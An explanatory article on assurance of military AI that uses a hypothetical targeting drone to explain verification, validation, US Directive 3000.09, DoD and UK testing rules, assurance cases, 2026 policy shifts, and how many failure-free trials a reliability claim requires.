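# Assurance of Military AI: What Can Be Verified, and How Far That Limits Use

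## What assurance means and why it is said to limit military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort imagery, plan supplies, steer vehicles and pick out targets. Before they rely on such a system, they need grounds for believing that it will behave acceptably in war. Engineers call confidence based on such grounds "assurance". Since at least 2010, defence scientists, first in the United States and later in Britain, have argued that assurance, more than the technology, limits how useful military AI can be.

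In a hypothetical case, an army has a small reconnaissance drone with a camera and a neural network that finds vehicles in the images. On the proving ground, the drone finds vehicles by itself, tracks them and distinguishes lorries from armoured carriers. The army has approved it only to draw a box around a possible target and send the image to an operator, who decides what the object is and whether anyone should attack it. The army could fit a warhead and let the drone choose its targets, which would make it an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It has not done so because it cannot show how the drone would behave.

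### The terms, applied to the drone

*Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. An operator who has flown with a drone for a month and come to like it has confidence, but whether he has assurance depends on what he has seen it do, and where. The stated use matters as much as the evidence. If a person checked each of the drone's suggestions, the army learns little from a record of good ones about how the drone would perform with nobody checking.

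Stating the use includes stating the *operating conditions*, the range of places, weather, targets, tasks and opposition for which the army approves the system. Engineers call this the operational design domain. For the drone it might be daylight, open farmland, no snow and a short list of vehicle types. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide by Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, gives a civilian parallel: nobody should expect a system designed for American interstates to perform well on British country roads.

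*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written specification. *Validation* means checking that the system does what its users need in real conditions. A drone might meet a specification to detect nine in ten vehicles at 1,500 metres and still fail validation, because its operators need to tell army lorries from farmers' lorries and the specification doesn't require that.

Both kinds of checking draw on *test and evaluation*, which means running a system under chosen conditions and judging the results. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force) describes how the US Air Force has traditionally split this work in two. In developmental testing, engineers check technical performance and compliance with the contract. In operational testing, ordinary military users try to carry out a mission with the system, in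 conditions as close as possible to combat. A system that fails operational testing goes back to the engineers.

*Certification* is a formal decision by an authority that the evidence suffices for a stated use. An official approved the drone to make suggestions but declined to approve anything more. Engineers present the evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, this is called a *safety case*. The evidence may concern how the developers built the system or how the finished product performs. Dstl wants it to include failures, because developers who find nothing against their own system have probably not looked hard enough.

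### Why a learned component has no line-by-line specification

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. The drone has both kinds of software. Its low-battery rule began as a sentence in the specification (return to base at 20 per cent charge), which engineers broke down into requirements on the battery sensor and the autopilot, and finally into a few lines of code. An inspector can follow that chain from the specification to the code or back. No such chain exists for recognising an armoured carrier, because nobody can write down what makes a patch of pixels a carrier from every angle and in every light. Instead, the developers collected labelled photographs, and a training program adjusted the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its answers mostly matched the labels.

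The photographs therefore express most of what the army wanted from the network. Dstl describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements, and the gaps can be hard to see. If every carrier in the collection stood on a road, the network may have learnt to treat roads as a sign of a carrier. The loss function, the formula that scores mistakes during training, expresses another part of the requirements. If it treats all mistakes alike, calling a school bus a carrier is penalised no more heavily than calling a lorry a bus, and whoever chose the formula made a decision, perhaps unknowingly, about civilian lives.

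The first problem is verification. An inspector can compare a neural network's answers with the labels on a set of test photographs, but cannot check individual lines of code against the specification. When the network misidentifies a bus, nobody can point to the faulty instruction, and the developers may not know what to change.

Engineers cannot test a learned component that processes images on every possible input. A greyscale picture of a million pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, can take 256 to the power of a million forms, a number of some 2.4 million digits. Ordinary software can also have too many inputs to test. A routine that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer checking a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Engineers trust such a routine because they can read the code and reason about every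 input at once. They largely cannot do this with a learned component, so they have to infer how it will handle new pictures from how it handled the ones they tested.

Most possible pictures are meaningless noise, which makes testing easier. Dstl advises testers to concentrate on the inputs that a system is likely to receive in operation, including two troublesome groups: inputs that arrive when something else has failed (mud on the lens) and inputs that an opponent has designed to deceive (a decoy, a painted pattern). But testers have to guess what belongs in each group. The National Academies committee called it certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use, as when a drone trained over summer farmland flies over snow.

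### Three official statements of the claim

The U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010) stated the claim early and clearly, though it referred to autonomy rather than AI. In this study, the service's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, set out where research money should go over the following decade. His leading conclusion was that far greater use of autonomous systems could bring enormous gains in capability and savings in manpower, but only with new methods of verification and validation. He wrote that methods already existed to extend autonomy well beyond the levels then in use, but that certification was the obstacle. Highly adaptive systems, he explained, have so many possible input states that testers can try only an insignificant fraction, so an authority could certify them for little beyond trivial tasks. He called this the greatest technical barrier in the near to middle term, and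 he named the same problem when Air & Space Forces Magazine asked him that year where he would put extra research money.

Dahm added that potential adversaries might field highly autonomous systems without any certification, and so gain advantages "that we deny ourselves" by demanding it. On this account, the limit is partly a choice, because a force could remove the certification barrier at once by no longer requiring evidence, whatever the consequences. He expected the research problem to take perhaps a decade or more to solve. Thirteen years later, the National Academies committee found that the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI, and that test procedures that had worked well for aircraft for seventy years failed when applied to AI.

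By 2016 the emphasis had moved from certification to trust. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, defined autonomy in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) as the result of delegating a decision to an entity that may act within set boundaries. It argued that a decision to deploy such a system must rest on trust that the system will perform effectively and that its use will not have unintended consequences that people deeply regret. Without that trust, forces will adopt autonomous systems only in extreme cases, such as missions they cannot perform otherwise. The Board also worried that people misapply a system when they trust it too much or too little.

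The Board also explained why commercial success is a poor guide to military use. A warehouse company can arrange the building to suit its robots, leave difficult cases to people, and expect nobody to attack the machines. An army often can do none of this. If software keeps learning in service, its initial verification also stops being adequate as the software changes. Yet the study as a whole argues for faster adoption, and the Federation of American Scientists objected in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* that the Board had not considered catastrophic failures in any depth. The Board treated lack of trust mainly as an obstacle to adoption and gave less thought to what might happen if the distrust were justified.

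Dstl wrote in 2021 that without assurance "we will not be able to benefit" from AI and autonomous systems. It warned against using systems too soon, while they are still unsafe, and too late, when the opportunity has passed. It also traced the difficulty of assurance to the reason people value autonomous systems, which is that they can respond to situations their designers did not foresee. Nobody can list in advance what a system should do in those situations.

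Agreement between three such bodies carries some weight, but the experts are agreeing about what ought to follow from the state of the art. Dahm supported the claim with reasoning about the number of input states. Dstl's main example of a withheld benefit, the rarity of driverless vehicles on the roads, is civilian. The Defense Science Board recorded that the vast majority of the US military's robots and unmanned vehicles were still under remote control, which fits the claim but also fits other explanations. In the same study, the Board expected reliable obstacle avoidance only in the near future and thought that machine understanding of a whole scene might be a long way off, so in 2016 the technology was also holding autonomy back.

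### The argument in steps

Put together, the three statements yield an argument that none of them sets out in full:

1. The military value of an AI system grows with the authority that people delegate to it.
2. People delegate authority only as far as they have justified confidence in the system.
3. Justified confidence needs evidence.
4. Evidence about how learned systems behave in war is scarce.
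5. So the value that armed forces can use falls short of what the technology could deliver.

Let V(a) be the value of a system with authority a, T the most authority the system could handle well, and E the most authority the evidence supports. If E is smaller than T, as step 4 implies, a force that grants the system only E gets V(E) and forgoes V(T) − V(E).

The size of that difference depends on the shape of V, and step 1 holds better for some tasks than for others. US policy, as the Board summarises it, distinguishes weapons that attack only what an operator has selected, weapons that choose for themselves while an operator can intervene, and weapons that need no operator after activation. For a drone under heavy jamming, the distance between these is enormous, since a drone that must ask permission is useless once the link fails. For a program that sorts imagery on an analyst's desk, V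 is nearly flat because the analyst gets most of the benefit from advice alone, so little is lost if evidence for a larger role is missing. The Board noted that the overwhelming majority of potential military uses are non-lethal.

Keeping a person in charge does not remove the need for evidence either. Greg Zacharias, a later chief scientist of the US Air Force, included a calculation in the slides for a 2016 talk (Zacharias, in *Autonomous Horizons*). Suppose the person is right 90 per cent of the time and the machine 85 per cent. If the two judge independently and the team succeeds whenever either is right, it succeeds in 1 − (0.10 × 0.15) = 98.5 per cent of cases. If the person works from the machine's output, so that both have to be right, the team succeeds in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5 per cent of cases, which is worse than the person alone. Real teams match neither model exactly, and people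 and machines often misjudge the same hard pictures. But the army that approved the drone only to make suggestions was still making an assumption about how its operators would treat them.

Step 3 leaves open how much evidence is enough. Dstl says this depends on risk, meaning the likelihood and consequences of failure, and on exposure, meaning how many systems operate and for how long. Ten drones over empty desert for a fortnight need less evidence than ten thousand over cities for years. A force can therefore raise E without new science by narrowing the operating conditions, though it gives up some of the value. Dstl admits that nobody has settled what level of assurance suits a given level of risk.

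The missing specification is only one cause of the scarcity in step 4. Wars are rare and differ from one another, and opponents adapt. Evidence also becomes outdated. According to Dstl, engineers have to test again whenever they change the data, the algorithm or the computer it runs on.

Step 2 is the weakest as it stands, because it can be read as a rule or as a description. Most people agree that people *should* delegate only as far as the evidence goes, but that often isn't what they do. They delegate according to the trust they feel, which can be more or less than the evidence supports. Zacharias's slides include a certified airliner with ordinary automation that touched down halfway along a runway at Kennedy Airport, about 50 knots too fast. The cause was probably a faulty automatic throttle, and the crew had apparently stopped watching the airspeed.

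A further difficulty with T is that nobody can know how much authority a system could handle well without evidence. The drone might do well on its own, or it might attack tractors. Anyone who says that missing assurance "locks up" value is therefore assuming that the value exists.

### Three readings of the limit

Depending on what becomes of step 2 in practice, "assurance limits military AI" can mean three different things.

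The claim that assurance limits military AI can mean that the rules forbid use. An authority examines the evidence, finds it insufficient and withholds approval, as the official did with the drone. The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems is one source of such rules. Dahm meant this in 2010. If he was right, there should be systems that work and that armed forces want, but that lack approval because there is too little evidence. One reason for caution is that the few examples of AI in Air Force programmes that the National Academies committee knew of, including Project Maven, were added after the main system was already in the field, outside the traditional acquisition process. If systems can enter use this way, approval rules may block fewer of them than they seem to.

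A second interpretation is that the limit lies with commanders and operators, who decline to use AI that the rules allow. The Defense Science Board leaned towards this view, as did Balis and O'Neill (2022) in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Balis and O'Neill argue that operators, commanders, political leaders and the public must all trust AI before forces can adopt it effectively for military decisions, and that reliable technology will not secure this trust without changes in training, command structures and institutions. Their paper builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a company that sells testing and assurance to armed forces. If this interpretation is right, approved systems would stand idle or people would routinely override their advice. Better test results might then change little, because the people whose trust is needed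 may never see them or may distrust the system for other reasons.

The third possibility is that forces do use the unassured system, and it fails. They deploy the drone because it did well in a demonstration, but when it meets the snow or the decoys, it delivers less than its makers promised, or does harm. This is what Dstl calls "too soon" and the Board calls an excess of trust. Worse performance in the field than in trials would be evidence of this. Assurance would let forces use a working system if rules or reluctance were the obstacle, but in this case it could only show them before deployment that the system doesn't work.

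The opposing view is that armed forces lose more by waiting for evidence than by fielding imperfect systems and correcting them in use.

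## Rules and approvals before a system is fielded

Following one weapon through the rules helps show how far they keep military AI out of use. Suppose the army with the reconnaissance drone is American and now wants the armed version, which would fly to an area, search for armoured carriers and attack those it found. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, makes clear that US policy does not ban weapons of this kind, although news reports often claim it does.

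### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive does not cover the drone in its present form because it is unarmed. If the army adds a warhead but an operator still selects every target, the drone becomes a semi-autonomous weapon and must meet the directive's testing requirements. Senior Pentagon officials have to approve the drone only if any of its modes would make it an autonomous weapon.

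The Department of Defense lets the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not. The same drone is therefore semi-autonomous when sent against the column at the ford and autonomous when sent against any armoured carrier in the valley. Only the valley mission triggers a senior review, although the network has to distinguish carriers from lorries on both missions.

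Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. The exemption covers weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, provided an operator supervises them and they attack equipment, not people. Since 2023 it has also covered supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Paul Scharre, who now works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. His *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) notes that the newer exemption does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. The exemptions all depend on what the weapon is for and what it shoots at, not on how much evidence exists for the system.

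### The two reviews and the waiver

The army needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. For smaller programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer, sign both approvals. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering also signs the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment also signs the second. A working group of officials from the policy, legal, testing and AI offices advises them.

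Before development, the three officials check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that plans exist to test the drone under realistic conditions. They also need a preliminary legal review.

Before fielding, they need results. Verification, validation and testing must by then have provided sufficient confidence that the drone:

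- functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures;
- completes its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander intends, and otherwise breaks off or asks an operator;
- is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

The geographic limit was new in 2023. Scharre reads it to mean that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon without bounds in space and time. Such bounds also help testers, who can concentrate on the conditions within them, such as those of one valley in summer. A drone under heavy jamming cannot get instructions from an operator, so it has to break off its attack if it can no longer keep to its limits.

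The directive sets no numerical limit on how often the drone may be wrong. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expected to help settle how safe such a weapon must be. Until thresholds exist, the three signatories decide what "rigorous", "realistic" and "sufficient" mean.

The army also needs a new review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that the officials approved. This rule can be hard to apply to a learned component that is updated often. Suppose the enemy repaints its carriers and the army retrains the network every month on new photographs. The Department of Defense wants the army to be able to do this, since officials must see before fielding that the army can reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct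 unintended behaviour. After changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work. But it is a matter of judgement whether twelve small updates add up to a substantial difference, and a reviewer who looked at each update alone might never find one.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive does not define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver does not cover the separate requirements for verification, validation and testing, or the general duty of legal review. On paper, the military must therefore still gather the evidence, but the senior officials no longer have to examine it.

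According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, and the act for 2025 requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any such weapons, so outsiders have little way of knowing how many systems the reviewers have approved or refused, or how many have been given waivers.

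### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

Under the 2012 directive, testing and training had to *ensure* that a weapon would behave as required. The department changed the wording in 2023, and they now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement.

The new wording is softer, but the old wording required something that no test programme can deliver for a learned component, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. An official could approve a neural network that picks targets only by reading "ensure" loosely, which meant relying on sufficient confidence without having to explain how much was sufficient. The new wording makes approval an open judgement about evidence, which fits the meaning of assurance.

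Requiring only sufficient confidence makes it harder to hold officials accountable. If the drone attacks a school bus, the army has plainly failed to ensure that it functions as anticipated. But the officials who approved it may still have had sufficient confidence based on the evidence they had, and this is hard to disprove unless they wrote down in advance what would count as sufficient.

Other passages of the 2023 text limit the softening. The Department of Defense ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a drone that might hit a bus needs stronger evidence than one that might hit a decoy. The stated purpose of the section on testing is still to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. But the glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not "achieving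 the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

### Operational testing for learned components

The directive leaves testing methods largely to other documents. The most specific one for operational testing is the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued in December 2024.

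The manual's most useful rule requires testers to withhold an independent test set from the developers. The drone's developers train the network on one set of photographs and tune its settings on a validation set from the same source. They share another test set with the testers, so that everyone judges the finished network in the same way. If all three sets come from the same proving ground, the network can score well on each by learning the peculiarities of that ground. The independent set must therefore share no pictures with the other three, represent real operations, and include conditions absent from the training data. It can also include spurious or faulty inputs.

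A secret set of photographs is much better evidence than a shared one, but it has limits. The testers may use synthetic pictures, so someone has to judge whether, for example, artificial snow looks enough like real snow. The set also loses some of its independence whenever testers describe a failure and the developers correct it. Testers can offset this by adding new pictures, which the manual provides for.

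Among the measures that a test plan must include are accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Precision is the share of the network's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Suppose there are 120 armoured carriers in the test pictures and the network labels 100 objects as carriers, of which 90 are. Then

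precision = 90 / 100 = 90 per cent, and recall = 90 / 120 = 75 per cent.

The 30 missed carriers may be the greater worry for the drone that only makes suggestions, but for the armed drone it is the ten objects wrongly identified as carriers. An accuracy figure can hide both kinds of mistake. If the pictures contain 10,000 objects, a network that makes these 40 mistakes is still 99.6 per cent accurate.

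The Department of Defense also requires testers to evaluate the network inside the complete system. Engineers may have to compress a network to fit the drone's small computer, and the compressed network may behave differently from the version that did well in the laboratory. Testers must also study the people, including whether operators can predict what the drone will do and notice when it does something unexpected. Live-fire testing, which examines how well a weapon survives attack and how lethal it is, must include attempts to poison the training data and deceive the network. Once the drone is in service, testers must detect data drift, a distribution shift that develops over time.

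To do all this, testers need access to the training data and technical details of the model. The manual makes programme managers responsible for providing both, and directs test organisations to help write that access into contracts. A data card records where the data came from and how people labelled them, and a model card records what the network is for, how it performed and where it is weak.

There is no general pass mark here either. The network has to reach the performance its own programme requires, so a weak requirement makes the test easy. The manual also focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, as the drone's does. It excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI (including the language models behind chatbots) until test procedures for them mature.

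### An assurance case for the drone

By now the army has photographs, flight records, code inspections and legal opinions. Different offices produced them for different purposes, and an assurance case arranges them into one argument. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out how the Pentagon might build one. Most of them worked in its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which sets the department's AI policy.

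In one approach to assurance, every system has the same top claim: within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, for as long as it exists. In the first phase, developers define the scope, break the top claim into sub-claims, and decide what evidence each needs and who will review it. They then repeatedly test and correct the system until the reviewers accept the assurance case. After fielding, they monitor the system and reopen the case when something important changes.

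For the armed drone, the top claim might be: "Throughout its service, the drone will destroy enemy armoured carriers without unacceptable risk to anyone else when used in daylight, over open farmland without snow, and within the area and time that a commander sets." A minimal case could have three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The drone recognises armoured carriers and leaves other vehicles alone | Scores on the independent photographs; flights by ordinary soldiers over farmland in two regions | Farmland unlike that of the two regions |
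| It attacks only inside the set area and time, and otherwise breaks off | Inspection of the hand-written code that enforces the limits; flights with the radio link and satellite navigation jammed | Rare combinations of faults |
| An opponent cannot trick it into attacking something else | None | The opponent's decoys, which nobody in the army has seen |

The top claim holds only if all three sub-claims do. Suppose the evidence justifies 98 per cent confidence in the claim about recognition and 99.9 per cent in the claim about limits. The probability that all three hold is then at most 98 per cent, and it could be close to zero because nothing is known about decoys. Another 50,000 photographs of ordinary farmland might raise the upper bound slightly but would not change the lower bound.

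The army could respond in several ways. It could exclude deception from the defined scope, which would fix the written argument, but Directive 3000.09 requires confidence against adaptive opponents, so the reviewers should reject that change. It could have a team build decoys and test the system against them, which would give evidence about those decoys and weaker evidence about others. It could require an operator to confirm each target, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous again. Or a senior official could review the gap and accept the risk.

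The framework allows that last choice. Kapusta and colleagues prescribe no level of performance or risk and few specific methods. They define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence, but they call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Stakeholders can therefore accept a case that lacks sufficient grounds. A commander under pressure may accept the drone with the decoy row empty, and the assurance case can at most make the empty row visible to whoever signs.

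Making gaps visible has some value, because separate offices can each approve a system and miss a fault that none of them checks for. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers look for ordinary software weaknesses and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability. Neither considers that a patterned sticker might fool the robot's vision and cause a dangerous movement. Kapusta and colleagues also expect one shared argument to save time, because developers would not have to repeat tests for each office. They leave templates and worked examples to future work, so this saving has not yet been shown.

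### The British route

British rules would already have covered the unarmed drone. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers AI across British defence, from reconnaissance software that recognises objects to language models in personnel departments. It leaves out only low-risk everyday tools such as predictive text. JSP 936 sorts projects by how serious their ethical risks are, while the American directive sorts weapons by what they do without an operator.

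Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that every AI project there has suitable assurance. When the drone passes from its developers to the units that fly it, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's executive board also sends a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

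Riskier projects need more senior approval. The organisation can approve projects with minor or moderate risks, a defence-wide body considers those with major risks, and the most serious go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI that helps to apply physical force receives special attention.

The Ministry of Defence weakens this arrangement by basing the level of approval on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Often the evidence has not yet established whether they do. A team that is too optimistic about its decoy filter could rate the drone's risk as moderate and keep the decision away from the people best placed to question it.

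JSP 936's testing rules resemble those in the American manual. Developers must keep training, test and verification data apart, and a separate team uses the verification data. Tests must cover the full range of operating conditions, including the extremes, and show that the system behaves safely outside that range. Where an AI system replaces people, its developers may argue that it is no riskier than the people were. That could be a fairer standard than perfection, provided someone has measured how often people make the same mistakes.

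Unlike the American documents, JSP 936 also prohibits AI outright in some cases. It recognises an "assurance risk", the risk that the assurance process itself will fall short because requirements are vague or behaviour is unpredictable. In applications where this risk is too great, "AI must not be adopted". This rule limits military AI for lack of evidence, but it does not specify how much risk is too much. The ministry's cover note is less strict, describing the document as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It lets teams that cannot yet comply assess the risk and plan a route to compliance. Auditors have examined how far defence organisations on both sides of the Atlantic comply and whether they have the staff to do so.

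*Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice from the military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, gives guidance on AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. This would include a network that steers the drone towards its target. Under the notice, someone has to assure a system built with AI as they would any other, with enough evidence of the right kind. But the notice also says that AI differs from ordinary software in its low-level requirements, the detailed instructions for how the software should achieve each result, and that these differences may create safety risks that are difficult to quantify. The regulator considers it "not currently possible to be prescriptive" about resolving them "without architectural mitigation".

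Because nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour to requirements line by line, the Authority has no set method for making one acceptable on its own. It can recommend a design in which the network's mistakes matter less, such as one with a conventionally developed monitor that keeps the whole system within bounds. It also considers testing every foreseeable condition infeasible.

The Military Aviation Authority therefore advises early users to choose methods such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, to freeze the network after training and to use it only in defined operating conditions. It warns that systems that keep adapting in flight would be hard to certify. For small uncrewed aircraft, the level of scrutiny depends partly on the danger to people other than the crew. The guidance does not prohibit AI, but it pushes designers to give the learned component less authority.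 This limit is less visible than a refusal because it would leave no record of a rejected system.

### Legal review and the UN talks

The Department of Defense also requires a legal review whenever it intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The review must address the law of war in particular. The armed drone needs a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding. Britain is bound by Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which requires parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Its Ministry of Defence also requires AI project teams to take legal advice at the start and again at relevant stages. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy.

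A legal review depends on the same evidence as the other approvals. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. A lawyer cannot judge whether commanders could follow this rule when using a drone without knowing how often it confuses army lorries with farmers' lorries, and in what conditions. If the testers do not know, the lawyer can restrict the drone to areas without farmers' lorries or assume an error rate.

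No international rule settles how much testing is enough. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and in a formal group of government experts since 2017. The Congressional Research Service notes that the group has considered political declarations and regulation, but the forum works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. The convention's review conference is due to meet in November 2026. As of early October, it has agreed nothing about testing.

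### The American changes of 2026

The American rules described so far date from 2023 and 2024. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy to accelerate the military use of AI. According to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any of the department's own requirements that slow the delivery of AI, but not those set by an act of Congress.

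The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, listed test and evaluation among the barriers, along with data sharing, contracting and the authorisation to run software on military networks. He said "we are blowing up these barriers", in remarks quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. By his account, the department now treats such barriers as operational risks because a delay can harm a force in war just as a faulty system can.

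Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 are departmental policy, so the board could apparently waive much of what they require, including the independent photographs, even though the directive reserves the waiver of senior reviews for the Deputy Secretary. The board could not waive duties set by law, such as the annual report on autonomous weapons. The manual cites several statutes as the basis for the Director's authority over testing, so there is probably some operational testing that the board could not waive either. It is less clear whether the department would have to tell Congress about a waiver from the board, because the 2026 act covers waivers under the directive and might not cover one granted through another channel.

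According to Air University, the barrier removal team is in the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Under Directive 3000.09, the same Under Secretary approves autonomous weapons before development and oversees the standards for developmental testing. The team that can set aside many of those standards therefore works in the office of the official who oversees them. That official may be well placed to tell a useless test from a necessary one, but the arrangement removes some of the separation that an independent check relies on.

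The strategy also calls for the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release. This is the department's fastest schedule, but most frontier models are generative, and in 2024 Manual 5000.101 excluded generative models, leaving their operational testing for later because test procedures were immature. Thirty days may be plenty of time to test a tool that drafts routine letters, but it is short for one that helps to plan attacks if testers must first find soldiers to use it in realistic conditions.

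Assurance became an official aim again on 5 June, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replacing a memorandum from the Biden administration. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* lists its four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies are to remove barriers to AI while maintaining oversight for reliability, privacy and civil liberties, and to update their rules on testing and risk management. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a move from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

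Both descriptions can be accurate, because much depends on rules that the memorandum requires agencies to write by set deadlines. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four-part framework to become requirements in government contracts (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The assurance pillar could strengthen the evidence for systems bought from private companies if those contracts guarantee testers access to training data and models, but it will add paperwork without strengthening the evidence if they only require a supplier to declare its product reliable.

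Crowell also told clients in June that the Pentagon would soon update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, and that the changes might be radical. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and to explain the reasons. For the armed drone, the most important passages are the two senior reviews and the phrase "sufficient confidence". A revision could drop the reviews but keep the phrase, which would leave the army to decide for itself how much confidence is sufficient.

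## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Directive 3000.09 does not specify how much confidence in the armed drone is "sufficient". Suppose the army decides to field the drone only if it is 95 per cent confident that the drone will attack a wrong object, such as a tractor or a school bus, less than once in 1,000 uses. It can calculate the number of trials it needs from these figures.

### Counting clean trials

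Let p be the probability that the drone attacks a wrong object in any one use. If the trials are independent of one another, the drone completes n of them without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A drone with p = 0.001, which is just too dangerous, would complete 100 trials cleanly about 90 per cent of the time, so 100 clean trials do little to rule out such a drone. The testers have to continue until a drone that bad would have had only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. For any confidence level C, the condition is

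(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For 95% confidence (C = 0.95) that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 (p = 0.001), n is 2,995. At this confidence level, 3/p is close enough to n for most purposes, so a limit of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. The same formula gives the failure rate that a given number of failure-free trials can rule out.

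| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 per cent |
| 100 | 3.0 per cent |
| 300 | 1.0 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent |
| 2,995 | 0.1 per cent |

An army may be able to afford only thirty live shots of an expensive missile. If all thirty succeed, the missile might still attack the wrong object in almost one use in ten.

Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a drone with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or worse would pass this test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the drone is good enough.

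If the drone attacks a tractor during the trials, the testers can still reach 95 per cent confidence, but they need more trials. They need enough that a drone with p = 0.001 would have at most one failure only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

Allowing one failure takes about 4,740 trials, and allowing two takes about 6,300. The army should set the permitted number of failures before testing starts. Testers who plan 2,995 trials with no failures allowed, then add more whenever something goes wrong, give a bad drone extra chances to pass, and their real confidence falls below 95 per cent.

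The test can also fail good drones. A drone that attacks a wrong object once in 2,000 uses is twice as safe as the army requires, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without such an error. For a drone that makes the error once in 10,000 uses, the chance is 74 per cent. Developers therefore have to build something much better than the requirement to be fairly sure of passing, which gives some support to the complaint that testing holds back sound weapons.

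In most of the trials, the drone can fly without a warhead and record what it would have attacked. At 30 flights a day, the army would finish in 100 days. For a cheap drone and a limit of one in 1,000, the number of trials is inconvenient but manageable.

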